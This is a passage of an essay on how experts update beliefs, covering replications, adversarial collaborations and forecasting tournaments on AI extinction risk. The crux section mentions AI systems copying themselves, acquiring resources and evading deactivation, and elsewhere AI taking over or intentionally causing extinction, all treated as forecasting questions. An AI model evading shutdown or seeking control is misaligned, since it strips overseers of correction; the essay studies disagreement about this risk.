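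The benchmark assumes that people trust the replication completely. A psychologist might reasonably suspect that the new laboratories changed something important, or that the effect only appears in certain settings. Suppose someone starts at 63 per cent and, having seen the result, thinks the replication had a 60 per cent chance of being a fair test and a 40 per cent chance of being irrelevant. They should end at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 63, or about 28 per cent, which is where the psychologists ended on average. On this reading, they updated perfectly but had moderate doubts about the replications.

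McDiarmid checked this by looking only at cases where the psychologist had called the replication "high quality" and its differences from the original minor. When these psychologists should have moved down, they ended at 17 per cent, against a benchmark of 4 per cent. Doubts about quality therefore seem to explain some of the gap but not all, although someone can give a study the top mark on a three-point scale and still not trust it completely. McDiarmid also assumed that opinions follow a bell curve when calculating the benchmark, but the psychologists' starting curves would have to be about 2.75 times narrower than assumed for the shortfall to disappear. The psychologists probably did underreact, though the exact amount is uncertain.

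### Personal investment

Psychologists who wanted a finding to survive were not much more stubborn than others. They lowered their probabilities more, mainly because they had started higher. Among people with the same starting probability, each extra point on a five-point scale of investment was associated with a final probability only about two percentage points higher. Strong believers did not clearly become more critical of a replication's methods once they knew it had failed. People who scored higher on an intellectual humility questionnaire changed their probabilities slightly more, while self-rated expertise in bias made no difference.

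Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, concluded that personal investment does not undermine updating. This may not apply to the researchers whose changes of mind attract attention. Participants judged findings from a pool of 35 experiments, so few can have been judging their own work, let alone a theory they had defended for decades. Many probably also guessed that the study was about changing one's mind, and psychologists know how an open-minded person is supposed to behave. Another 482 people completed the first round but did not accept the invitation to the second.

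### When researchers overreact

Metascience's *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?* found the opposite error, in which scientists adjusted their beliefs too much. It followed 214 scientists who were contributing to one or more of six multi-laboratory replications, and asked for their beliefs before data collection, after they learned their own laboratory's result, and after they learned everyone's. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, largely regardless of the size of the effect they had found.

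It is a mistake to treat every non-significant result as evidence against an effect. Suppose a laboratory tests 80 people in two equal groups and finds an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. This is not quite significant by the usual standard, but it is about five times as probable if the true effect is 0.4 as if there is none. An observed effect of exactly zero would also be non-significant, but it would favour no effect over an effect of 0.4 by about five to one. A researcher who stops believing in the effect after either result has moved in the wrong direction in the first case.

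The two studies may not conflict. Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. One laboratory's result is weak evidence, while a replication with thousands of participants is strong. The scientists in the second study had also helped to run the replications, so they had less reason to doubt them. If this explanation is right, a researcher's decision to abandon a hypothesis deserves less weight when it follows one failed experiment of their own than when it follows the combined results.

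### The adversarial collaboration protocol

In most disputes, each side can dismiss the other's experiments as unfair. An adversarial collaboration, a study that disputing researchers design together, is meant to prevent this by having both sides agree beforehand on which results would support each position. Some of these collaborations, including one on the risks of artificial intelligence, rely on discussion, but most collect new data.

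The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularise adversarial collaboration, although his first experience of it was discouraging. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalled disagreeing with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment that he thought her theory could not explain, and she would agree that his expected result would contradict it. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would reconcile it with her theory. When she finally designed a test of his view and he lost, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people become cleverer at defending a theory once they know which result they have to explain. Before the experiment, it is easier to concede that a result would count against the theory than to reason from the theory to a result that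 doesn't follow from it.

Kahneman later worked with Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed with him about a famous puzzle. People often judge it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were making a logical error, while Hertwig thought they understood the words differently from how the experimenters intended. Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, acted as arbiter and kept the records. In 2001, the three published a protocol based on the experience. Under it, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment. A side that loses can therefore use hindsight to explain the result, but it has to turn that explanation into a prediction and test it.

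After three experiments, Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed, so they wrote separate discussions of the results. Kahneman eventually concluded that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and he included himself. He had publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after the studies of behavioural priming behind it were largely discredited. (Priming researchers claimed, for example, that people walk more slowly after thinking about old age.) But he could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result.

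The verdict is too strong as a general claim. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study lowered their probabilities by an average of 35 percentage points when the evidence called for lower ones. The verdict better describes how theorists treat their own theories. In his retraction, Kahneman gave up the findings but kept the wider view of the mind that he had used them to support.

### Three theories of working memory

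If theorists rarely change their minds after a joint experiment, it may be because the experiment gave them no reason to. The best illustration is a collaboration of several years between three camps of researchers who study working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use. Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020), who took part in it, describe it in *How do scientific views change?*.

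Multicomponent theorists think the brain has specialised systems for different kinds of material and mental work. Time-based resource-sharing theorists think memories decay unless a person rehearses them or refreshes them with attention, which other tasks also need. Embedded-processes theorists think people hold about three items in a limited focus of attention. To compare these theories, the camps showed people a short list of letters, gave them ten seconds of simple sums, and then asked them to recall the letters. They set the difficulty of each task so that each person got about 80 per cent right when doing it alone. If the two tasks compete for attention, doing both should make performance worse. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reported the first four experiments, and a later one covered people aged 18 to 81.

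| Result | Multicomponent | Time-based | Embedded processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters barely affected the sums | Predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Doing the sums made people forget more letters | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| The cost of doing both grew with age | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Old and young were equally good at prioritising one task | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |

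Each camp was right about two of the four results. If the results deserve equal weight, researchers had reason to become less sure of their own theory but little reason to switch to another camp's.

The camps agreed that no current theory was adequate and made small changes to their own, which brought the theories' predictions closer together. Cowan and colleagues admit that their views remain "rather entrenched". They suspect that any one of the groups, working alone, would have presented the same results as more favourable to its own theory.

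Later statements from the multicomponent camp suggest that its members have not moved far. Robert Logie, the camp's leading member in the project, argued in a 2023 lecture, *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, that long-running debates may be resolvable by studying the different strategies people use for the same task. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, proponents praised the collaboration for making researchers study each other's theories in depth, and wrote that most theories can be seen as sharing core features with their own.

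### Two theories of consciousness

A larger test compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons can influence itself, and the theory's proponents locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Leading proponents of both theories co-signed the plan for the test, published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

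Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams measured brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull.

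The first prediction was about where in the brain a computer could detect what someone was seeing. Workspace theorists expected it to detect both the type of image and its orientation in the prefrontal cortex. It detected the type there but mostly not the orientation, although the participants had plainly seen it. It could detect both at the back of the brain.

The second prediction was about how the brain maintains an experience. Integrated information theorists predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image was visible. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes there showed it, but that was enough to pass the agreed test. The signal for a face's orientation, however, faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. Workspace theorists predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes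 showed this pattern, though 123 responded when the image appeared.

The third prediction was about synchronised activity between brain areas. Integrated information theorists expected synchrony within the back of the brain to last throughout the experience, but it was brief. Workspace theorists expected brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects. The measure chosen in advance didn't show this, but another measure the teams tried afterwards did.

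Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories, and left readers to decide between them. The biggest problem for integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony, and for workspace theory it was the missing second burst. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing burst, because the electrodes detected similar responses elsewhere in the brain.

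Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. The integrated information theorists did acknowledge that their third prediction had failed, but they thought this was quite possibly due to sparse electrode coverage, and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than predicted. They presented the other two results as support for their theory. Workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

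A researcher involved in a related project wrote in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* that a theory's main proponents are very unlikely to change their minds "whatever the outcome", though other people might. If so, an onlooker can learn little from the proponents keeping their views. It would be more useful to know whether opinions changed among researchers who understood the experiment but had no theory of their own to defend.

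### Which political camp updates less?

One adversarial collaboration was about belief change itself. Some political psychologists think conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, some think the two are about equally rigid, and others think people at both extremes are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought the three camps together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. Their participants were 6,181 members of the American public, not researchers, but the project shows how hard it is to measure which side of a dispute is more stubborn.

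The adversaries listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. The only one they could agree on was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then tested pairs of political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. In one pair, the first statement was that Republicans are more intolerant of other ethnic groups than Democrats are, and the second was that Democrats are more intolerant of other political attitudes. Participants saw one statement from each pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it, and rated it again.

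In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less, and there were some signs that this tendency was stronger on the right. All these differences are tiny compared with the variation within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liberal in the first study would have moved further than a randomly chosen conservative only about 53 per cent of the time, so someone's reluctance to move is almost useless as a clue to their politics.

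Moving less was also not clearly a fault. Bowes and colleagues had no benchmark for how far each person should have moved, and someone who already rated a statement at 90 had little room to go higher. Even a large difference between the groups would not have shown which was right about the statements.

All three camps accepted the figures, but they had deliberately not agreed on how big a difference would matter. Researchers who expected conservatives to be more rigid could point out that the differences mostly went in that direction, while those who expected no difference could reply that the effects were close to zero. If each camp had named a minimum beforehand, such as five points, at least one would have had to admit that its prediction had failed.

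### What the adversaries report

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. Of the 29 scholars who replied, from 13 projects, about 34 per cent described some change in beliefs, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Almost all said they would take part in such a project again. Tetlock and Clark were also part of the ideology collaboration.

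None of the adversaries who replied thought that the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. This would be very hard to believe if most projects had produced a clear winner, since about half of the adversaries should then have lost. Isch and colleagues consider whether most results really were mixed or people interpreted them in their own favour. The team contacted 87 people and heard from nobody whose project had collapsed, so losers may also have been less willing to reply. An arbiter who had overseen several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but added that "the results so far have not warranted that".

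The working-memory results support the arbiter's view. When data are mixed, a reasonable person might become less confident without changing sides, so conversion is a poor measure of whether adversaries respond to the data. Isch and colleagues' finding that a third of the scholars said beliefs had shifted is compatible with this, but the study relied on recollection and did not measure how confident anyone was before and after.

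### When it is reasonable to explain a failure away

A theory usually combines a central idea with more detailed claims about how it works, and a failed prediction may show only that one of the details is wrong. Suppose a theorist has a credence of 0.80 in the central idea and 0.40 in a particular version of it. An experiment should detect a certain signal 90 per cent of the time if that version is right and 10 per cent of the time if it is wrong, whether or not the central idea is true. If the experiment finds no signal, the theorist's credence in the version should fall from 0.40 to 0.07, but their credence in the central idea should fall only from 0.80 to 0.69. The theorist can therefore reasonably say that the theory has survived, as long as they admit that this version of it is probably wrong.

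They can't do this indefinitely. If the theorist proposes a new version each time, gives it half of the central idea's remaining credence, and sees it fail the same kind of test, credence in the central idea falls to 0.55 after the second failure, 0.41 after the third and 0.28 after the fourth. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar distinction without numbers, calling a series of changes progressive if the theory goes on accounting for new evidence and degenerating if the changes only protect it from refutation. Cowan and colleagues think it is fine for researchers to try to save a favourite theory with progressive changes, but point out that each theorist may believe that only their rivals are making degenerating ones.

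Written predictions help an onlooker judge such disputes. A theorist who gives a result a 90 per cent probability beforehand leaves only 10 per cent for every reason it might not appear. If the rival theory gave the result a 20 per cent probability, its absence favours the rival by 80 to 10, or 8 to 1, however ingenious the theorist's later explanation. A theorist who was 90 per cent confident in their own theory should now be about 53 per cent confident. One who was 99 per cent confident should still be about 93 per cent confident, so an extremely confident theorist may reasonably hold out.

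The exception is new information about the experiment itself. If a machine turns out to have been broken, a negative result was likely whichever theory was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The integrated information theorists' point about electrodes is an example. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where they expected synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and anyone can check those numbers without knowing how the test came out. But one of the scanners found no sustained synchrony either, and the leading theorists had agreed before data collection that combining several methods was the most conclusive approach. The electrode excuse therefore deserves some weight, but less than if the electrodes had been the only evidence.

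It also matters whether an explanation leads to a new test. The integrated information theorists suggested that denser recordings in animals might settle the question. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, two leading proponents of integrated information theory. If good coverage of the relevant areas still reveals no sustained synchrony, proponents will no longer be able to attribute its absence to inadequate recordings.

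Readers can also use the written record to spot selective scoring. Integrated information theorists counted it as support that they could detect images from the back of the brain. But the agreed plan had listed this prediction as non-critical for their theory. Since a failure would hardly have counted against the theory, the success should be treated as weak support.

Commitments are less useful when they leave out how much each prediction matters. In the working-memory project, the camps often had to make predictions under time pressure and sometimes could not record which ones followed from the theory and which they had added because the form required an answer. In the consciousness project, the proponents ranked their predictions, but the pass marks were lenient, since success with one feature of an image could make up for failure with another. The plan also stated that theorists could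 keep the mathematical core of their theory and change their minds about where in the brain it applied.

A better commitment would state how confident each side is in its theory and how confident it should be after each possible result. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study did something close to this when they predicted their own responses. On average they moved at least as far as they had predicted, though they were judging other people's findings. Isch and colleagues recommend surveying adversaries before and after they collaborate, which would show whether theorists also move as far as they predict when the findings are their own.

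## Whether argument alone moves experts, and towards the truth

New data can in principle settle a dispute about memory or priming, but nobody can run an experiment to find out whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by 2100. People who disagree about that mostly have to argue. In two projects, well-informed people argued about it for months while researchers recorded their credences, which barely changed.

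### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were experts on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These incentives should deny rewards to persuasive falsehoods once outcomes are known, but the outcomes for 2100 will be known too late to reward anyone.

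*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end the median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. To move from the lower figure to the higher, a superforecaster would have needed evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction by 2100 as if it won't. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about other causes of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI.

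Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion had not materially moved either side. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they point out that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak support, because anyone who expects the danger to begin only when AI surpasses humans would forecast the same way. They also found that these people overestimated how high everyone else's long-range forecasts would be, which is harder to excuse.

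Critics blamed the tournament instead. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and admitted being "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped". If they were right, a longer discussion between better-prepared people should have brought the sides closer.

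### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute tried this with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1 per cent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. People at or close to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended most of them. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

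Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds.

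| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised their forecast | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |

The table leaves out one sceptic who only corrected a typing error. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but it hardly narrowed in terms of the evidence needed to close it. To adopt the concerned group's view, a sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 at the start and about 208 at the end.

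Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the public and political response to AI risk, which had grown after the language model GPT-4 was released that spring. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason. Only two participants gave reasons that sound like they came from discussion or study. One had found that early humans' effect on related species was less bleak than expected, and the other had come to think that AI might take over without causing extinction. The sixth gave no reason.

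The sceptics' accounts are more varied. One raised a forecast from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent after deciding that the period when AI was gaining control but was not yet clearly superior could be dangerous. Another doubled a forecast "in light of most people being above me", though the final figure was still lower than the first.

A third sceptic started at 0.000001 per cent. During a call, this person saw perhaps a 50 per cent chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must already be too low. The reasoning was sound, because a coherent person can't give more than a 50 per cent chance to their credence ever doubling. The sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The hundredfold rise is mainly a sign that the original number meant very little,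 although a rise that large would normally suggest strong evidence.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the stalemate, one of which was that participants hadn't engaged with or understood the other side. The hours participants spent count against this, as does a final survey asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported the concerned side's arguments that AI was improving fast, that making it share human aims is a difficult technical problem, and that competition may make developers careless.

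A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would also require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Misunderstanding may therefore have contributed to the disagreement, but it is unlikely to explain why one group's median was more than 100 times the other's.

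### What a crux is worth

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name cruxes, questions whose answers would change their credences on the main dispute. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it happened.

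Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful a crux was by its value of information, which is how much a person expects their forecast to improve once they know the answer. They scored a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If learning the answer moves someone's credence from p to q, and q is then the right credence, the expected gain is

gain = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

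The value of the crux is the average of the gains from the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

In one of their examples, Alice has a 20 per cent credence in catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, her credence will rise to 28 per cent, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7 per cent. The gains, using base-10 logarithms, are 0.0080 and 0.0027 respectively.

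value = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217 for Alice, and the crux is worth about 2 per cent of that. Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement gives almost the same result, since Alice's expected movement is 0.0034, about 2 per cent of her uncertainty of 0.16.

Alice's crux would have been among the better ones for the concerned group. Each participant's best crux was worth more, with a median of 5.3 per cent of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics. Some popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

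### Why the best crux closes so little

A crux can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The question that did most to bring pairs of opponents together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In two slightly different wordings, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

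| Credence in catastrophe | Now | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael 31.5 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22 per cent and report that the expected gap falls by about 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48. They use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, but a plain weighted average of the two possible gaps also gives a fall of roughly one point, to about 21.7.

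The martingale property explains why the expected narrowing is so small. The expected gap stays at 22.7 under Yael's probabilities, because a coherent person can't expect their own credence to fall on average. It drops to 20.9 under Blake's, because Blake thinks Yael is too confident that testers will find these abilities. All of the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about the crux, which is modest. If testers do find the abilities, Yael and Blake will be further apart than they are now.

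A much better crux is possible in theory. Two people could agree that extinction is very likely if some event happens and very unlikely if it doesn't, and disagree only about whether it will happen. Learning whether it happened would then remove nearly all their disagreement about extinction. The participants' sharpest disagreement about an event was over a longer-range question, whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 per cent chance and the median sceptic 2 per cent, and every sceptic's forecast was below the lowest concerned one. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI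 to come.

### Each side waits for its own converts

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say that their probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the group's median forecast would fall from 25 to 6 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 5 per cent or more. If so, the sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1.

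These participants treated conversions as evidence, but mainly conversions on their own side. The median sceptic would not react at all if the safety researchers became less worried. The concerned group would learn something from the superforecasters, but relative to the maximum, it would be less than a fifth of what they would learn from the safety researchers.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly not planning to defer to their peers, but probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, some surprising new evidence must have appeared. One sceptic said of the safety researchers, "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind." This is sensible, but it makes agreement harder to reach. If each group waits for its own members to change their minds first, a good argument may have no effect until it has persuaded someone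 both groups trust.

### A crux that was worth little

One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving any of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems unsolved as of 2023. Under the project's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether an AI system supplied the key pieces of a solution.

The sceptics thought a spectacular result in mathematics more likely than the concerned group did, with a median of 20 per cent against 10, but neither group expected to learn much from whether it happened. For the median sceptic, the information had zero value. The median concerned participant expected their own estimate to be 20 per cent if it happened and about 24 per cent if it didn't. By these forecasts, even such a result should change the dispute little. Most of the cruxes run until 2030.

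### The same worry on a different timetable

The groups' views of the long run were much closer. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. Participants also estimated when AI might first cause extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. Their median answers follow.

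| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

These figures suggest that the sceptics also took the risk seriously. One told the others, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Compared with the concerned group, they expected machines to take much longer to master physical tasks and society to take longer to adopt the machines. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

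But the agreement comes partly from grouping very different outcomes together. On the narrower question of whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the groups' medians were 12 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Timing explains some of the dispute, but the groups also disagreed about how likely an advanced AI would be to develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

### Two ways to multiply

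The remaining explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. Sceptics relied on how often similar things had happened before and distrusted long theoretical arguments. "[R]eality usually overwhelms theory," Blake said on a call. Concerned participants thought past frequencies were a poor guide to something as new as a machine more intelligent than people.

As a concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out, sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. If each list has four independent items, each with a probability of one half, the first method gives extinction a probability of about 6 per cent and the second about 94 per cent. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so to settle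 the disagreement the two sides would have to argue about which list describes the world and whether its items are independent.

Commenters on the institute's summary doubted that this was a general difference in outlook. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, since if it doesn't, trusting them here might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whatever kind of evidence they prefer. The project covered only one dispute, so we can't tell from it which of these explanations is right.

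### Two readings of the stalemate

One commenter concluded from the sceptics' refusal to move that if an argument can't persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long, complicated arguments about the future. The commenter would have thought quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1 or 2 per cent. In the commenter's view, the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas people who work on AI safety may be among the most important in history if they are right.

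A defender of the argument can reply that these forecasters were the wrong judges. Superforecasters proved themselves mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days. Nothing shows that the same habits work for an unprecedented event decades away. A habit of expecting little change may work well over 214 days but badly over 77 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters were only about as accurate as the experts on the tournament questions that had closed by mid-2025.

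The selection of the sceptics also matters, because their forecasts were still below 1 per cent after four months of the tournament. Suppose half of all good forecasters are open to long theoretical arguments. A strong argument persuades 60 per cent of this half each time they hear one, a weak argument persuades 10 per cent, and neither persuades anyone else. If 11 forecasters chosen at random hear an argument and all remain unpersuaded, the likelihood ratio is about 29 to 1 against the argument being strong.

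If the organisers instead choose 11 people who have heard the argument once and rejected it, the ratio falls to about 4.6 to 1. A strong argument would already have persuaded most of the people open to it, so few of those left could be persuaded. The rates are invented, but on any similar figures both readings are partly right, because the refusal still counts against the argument, though much less than the commenter thought.

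Lack of knowledge is a less convincing excuse. It may apply to the tournament, but by the end of the second project the sceptics had spent about 80 hours on the subject and could state most of the opposing case. They were mainly unwilling to give that kind of argument much weight. Whether this is a fault depends on how often such arguments have been right, which neither group tried to measure.

The organisers also selected the concerned participants, choosing people they expected to put the risk above 10 per cent, and most of these people presumably knew the usual objections. If the sceptics' refusal to move is evidence against the case for AI risk, the concerned group's refusal to come down to 1 per cent is evidence against the sceptics' case, and both should be discounted to the same degree. Onlookers who count only one group's refusal will end up with the view they already held.

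### An audience that did move

Less experienced audiences are easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares was also one of the five safety researchers named in the concerned group's best crux. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

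Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints of these ranges. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
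|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One person who had heard nothing at all before is missing from the table.

If the arguments were good, we would expect this pattern, in which newcomers changed their views more than people who already knew the arguments and had taken them into account. But we would also expect it if the arguments were bad and well presented, because newcomers would know fewer of the counterarguments. The pattern is about equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

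The experts' credences are slightly better evidence. Before the event, people's estimates did not vary noticeably with how much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who had heard less gave higher estimates. If familiarity with the subject brings knowledge, the newcomers moved away from the better-informed people. They also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. However, only ten people called themselves experts and only two changed their answer, so this is little more than a reason for caution.

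The study also had no comparison group, and its audience had chosen to attend and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used a stronger design, in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. People remained much more concerned about the immediate risks than about the catastrophic ones. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a message on people's worries, but they can't show whether the worries are justified.

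Losing a debate doesn't settle much about who is right either. An audience's verdict is useful evidence only if audiences tend to prefer the side that is right. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* asks whether the side that thinks AI threatens humanity's existence lost a public debate on the question. Its writer, who supports that side and admitted to being biased, still thought that an opponent had dismissed leading experts' fears without giving any evidence.

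### Persuasion when the answer is known

To find out whether argument moves people towards the truth, experimenters need questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes such an experiment on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about these subjects. Some heard a debate between AI systems, and others heard a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The experimenters recorded how far the judges' beliefs moved, how often they were right, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

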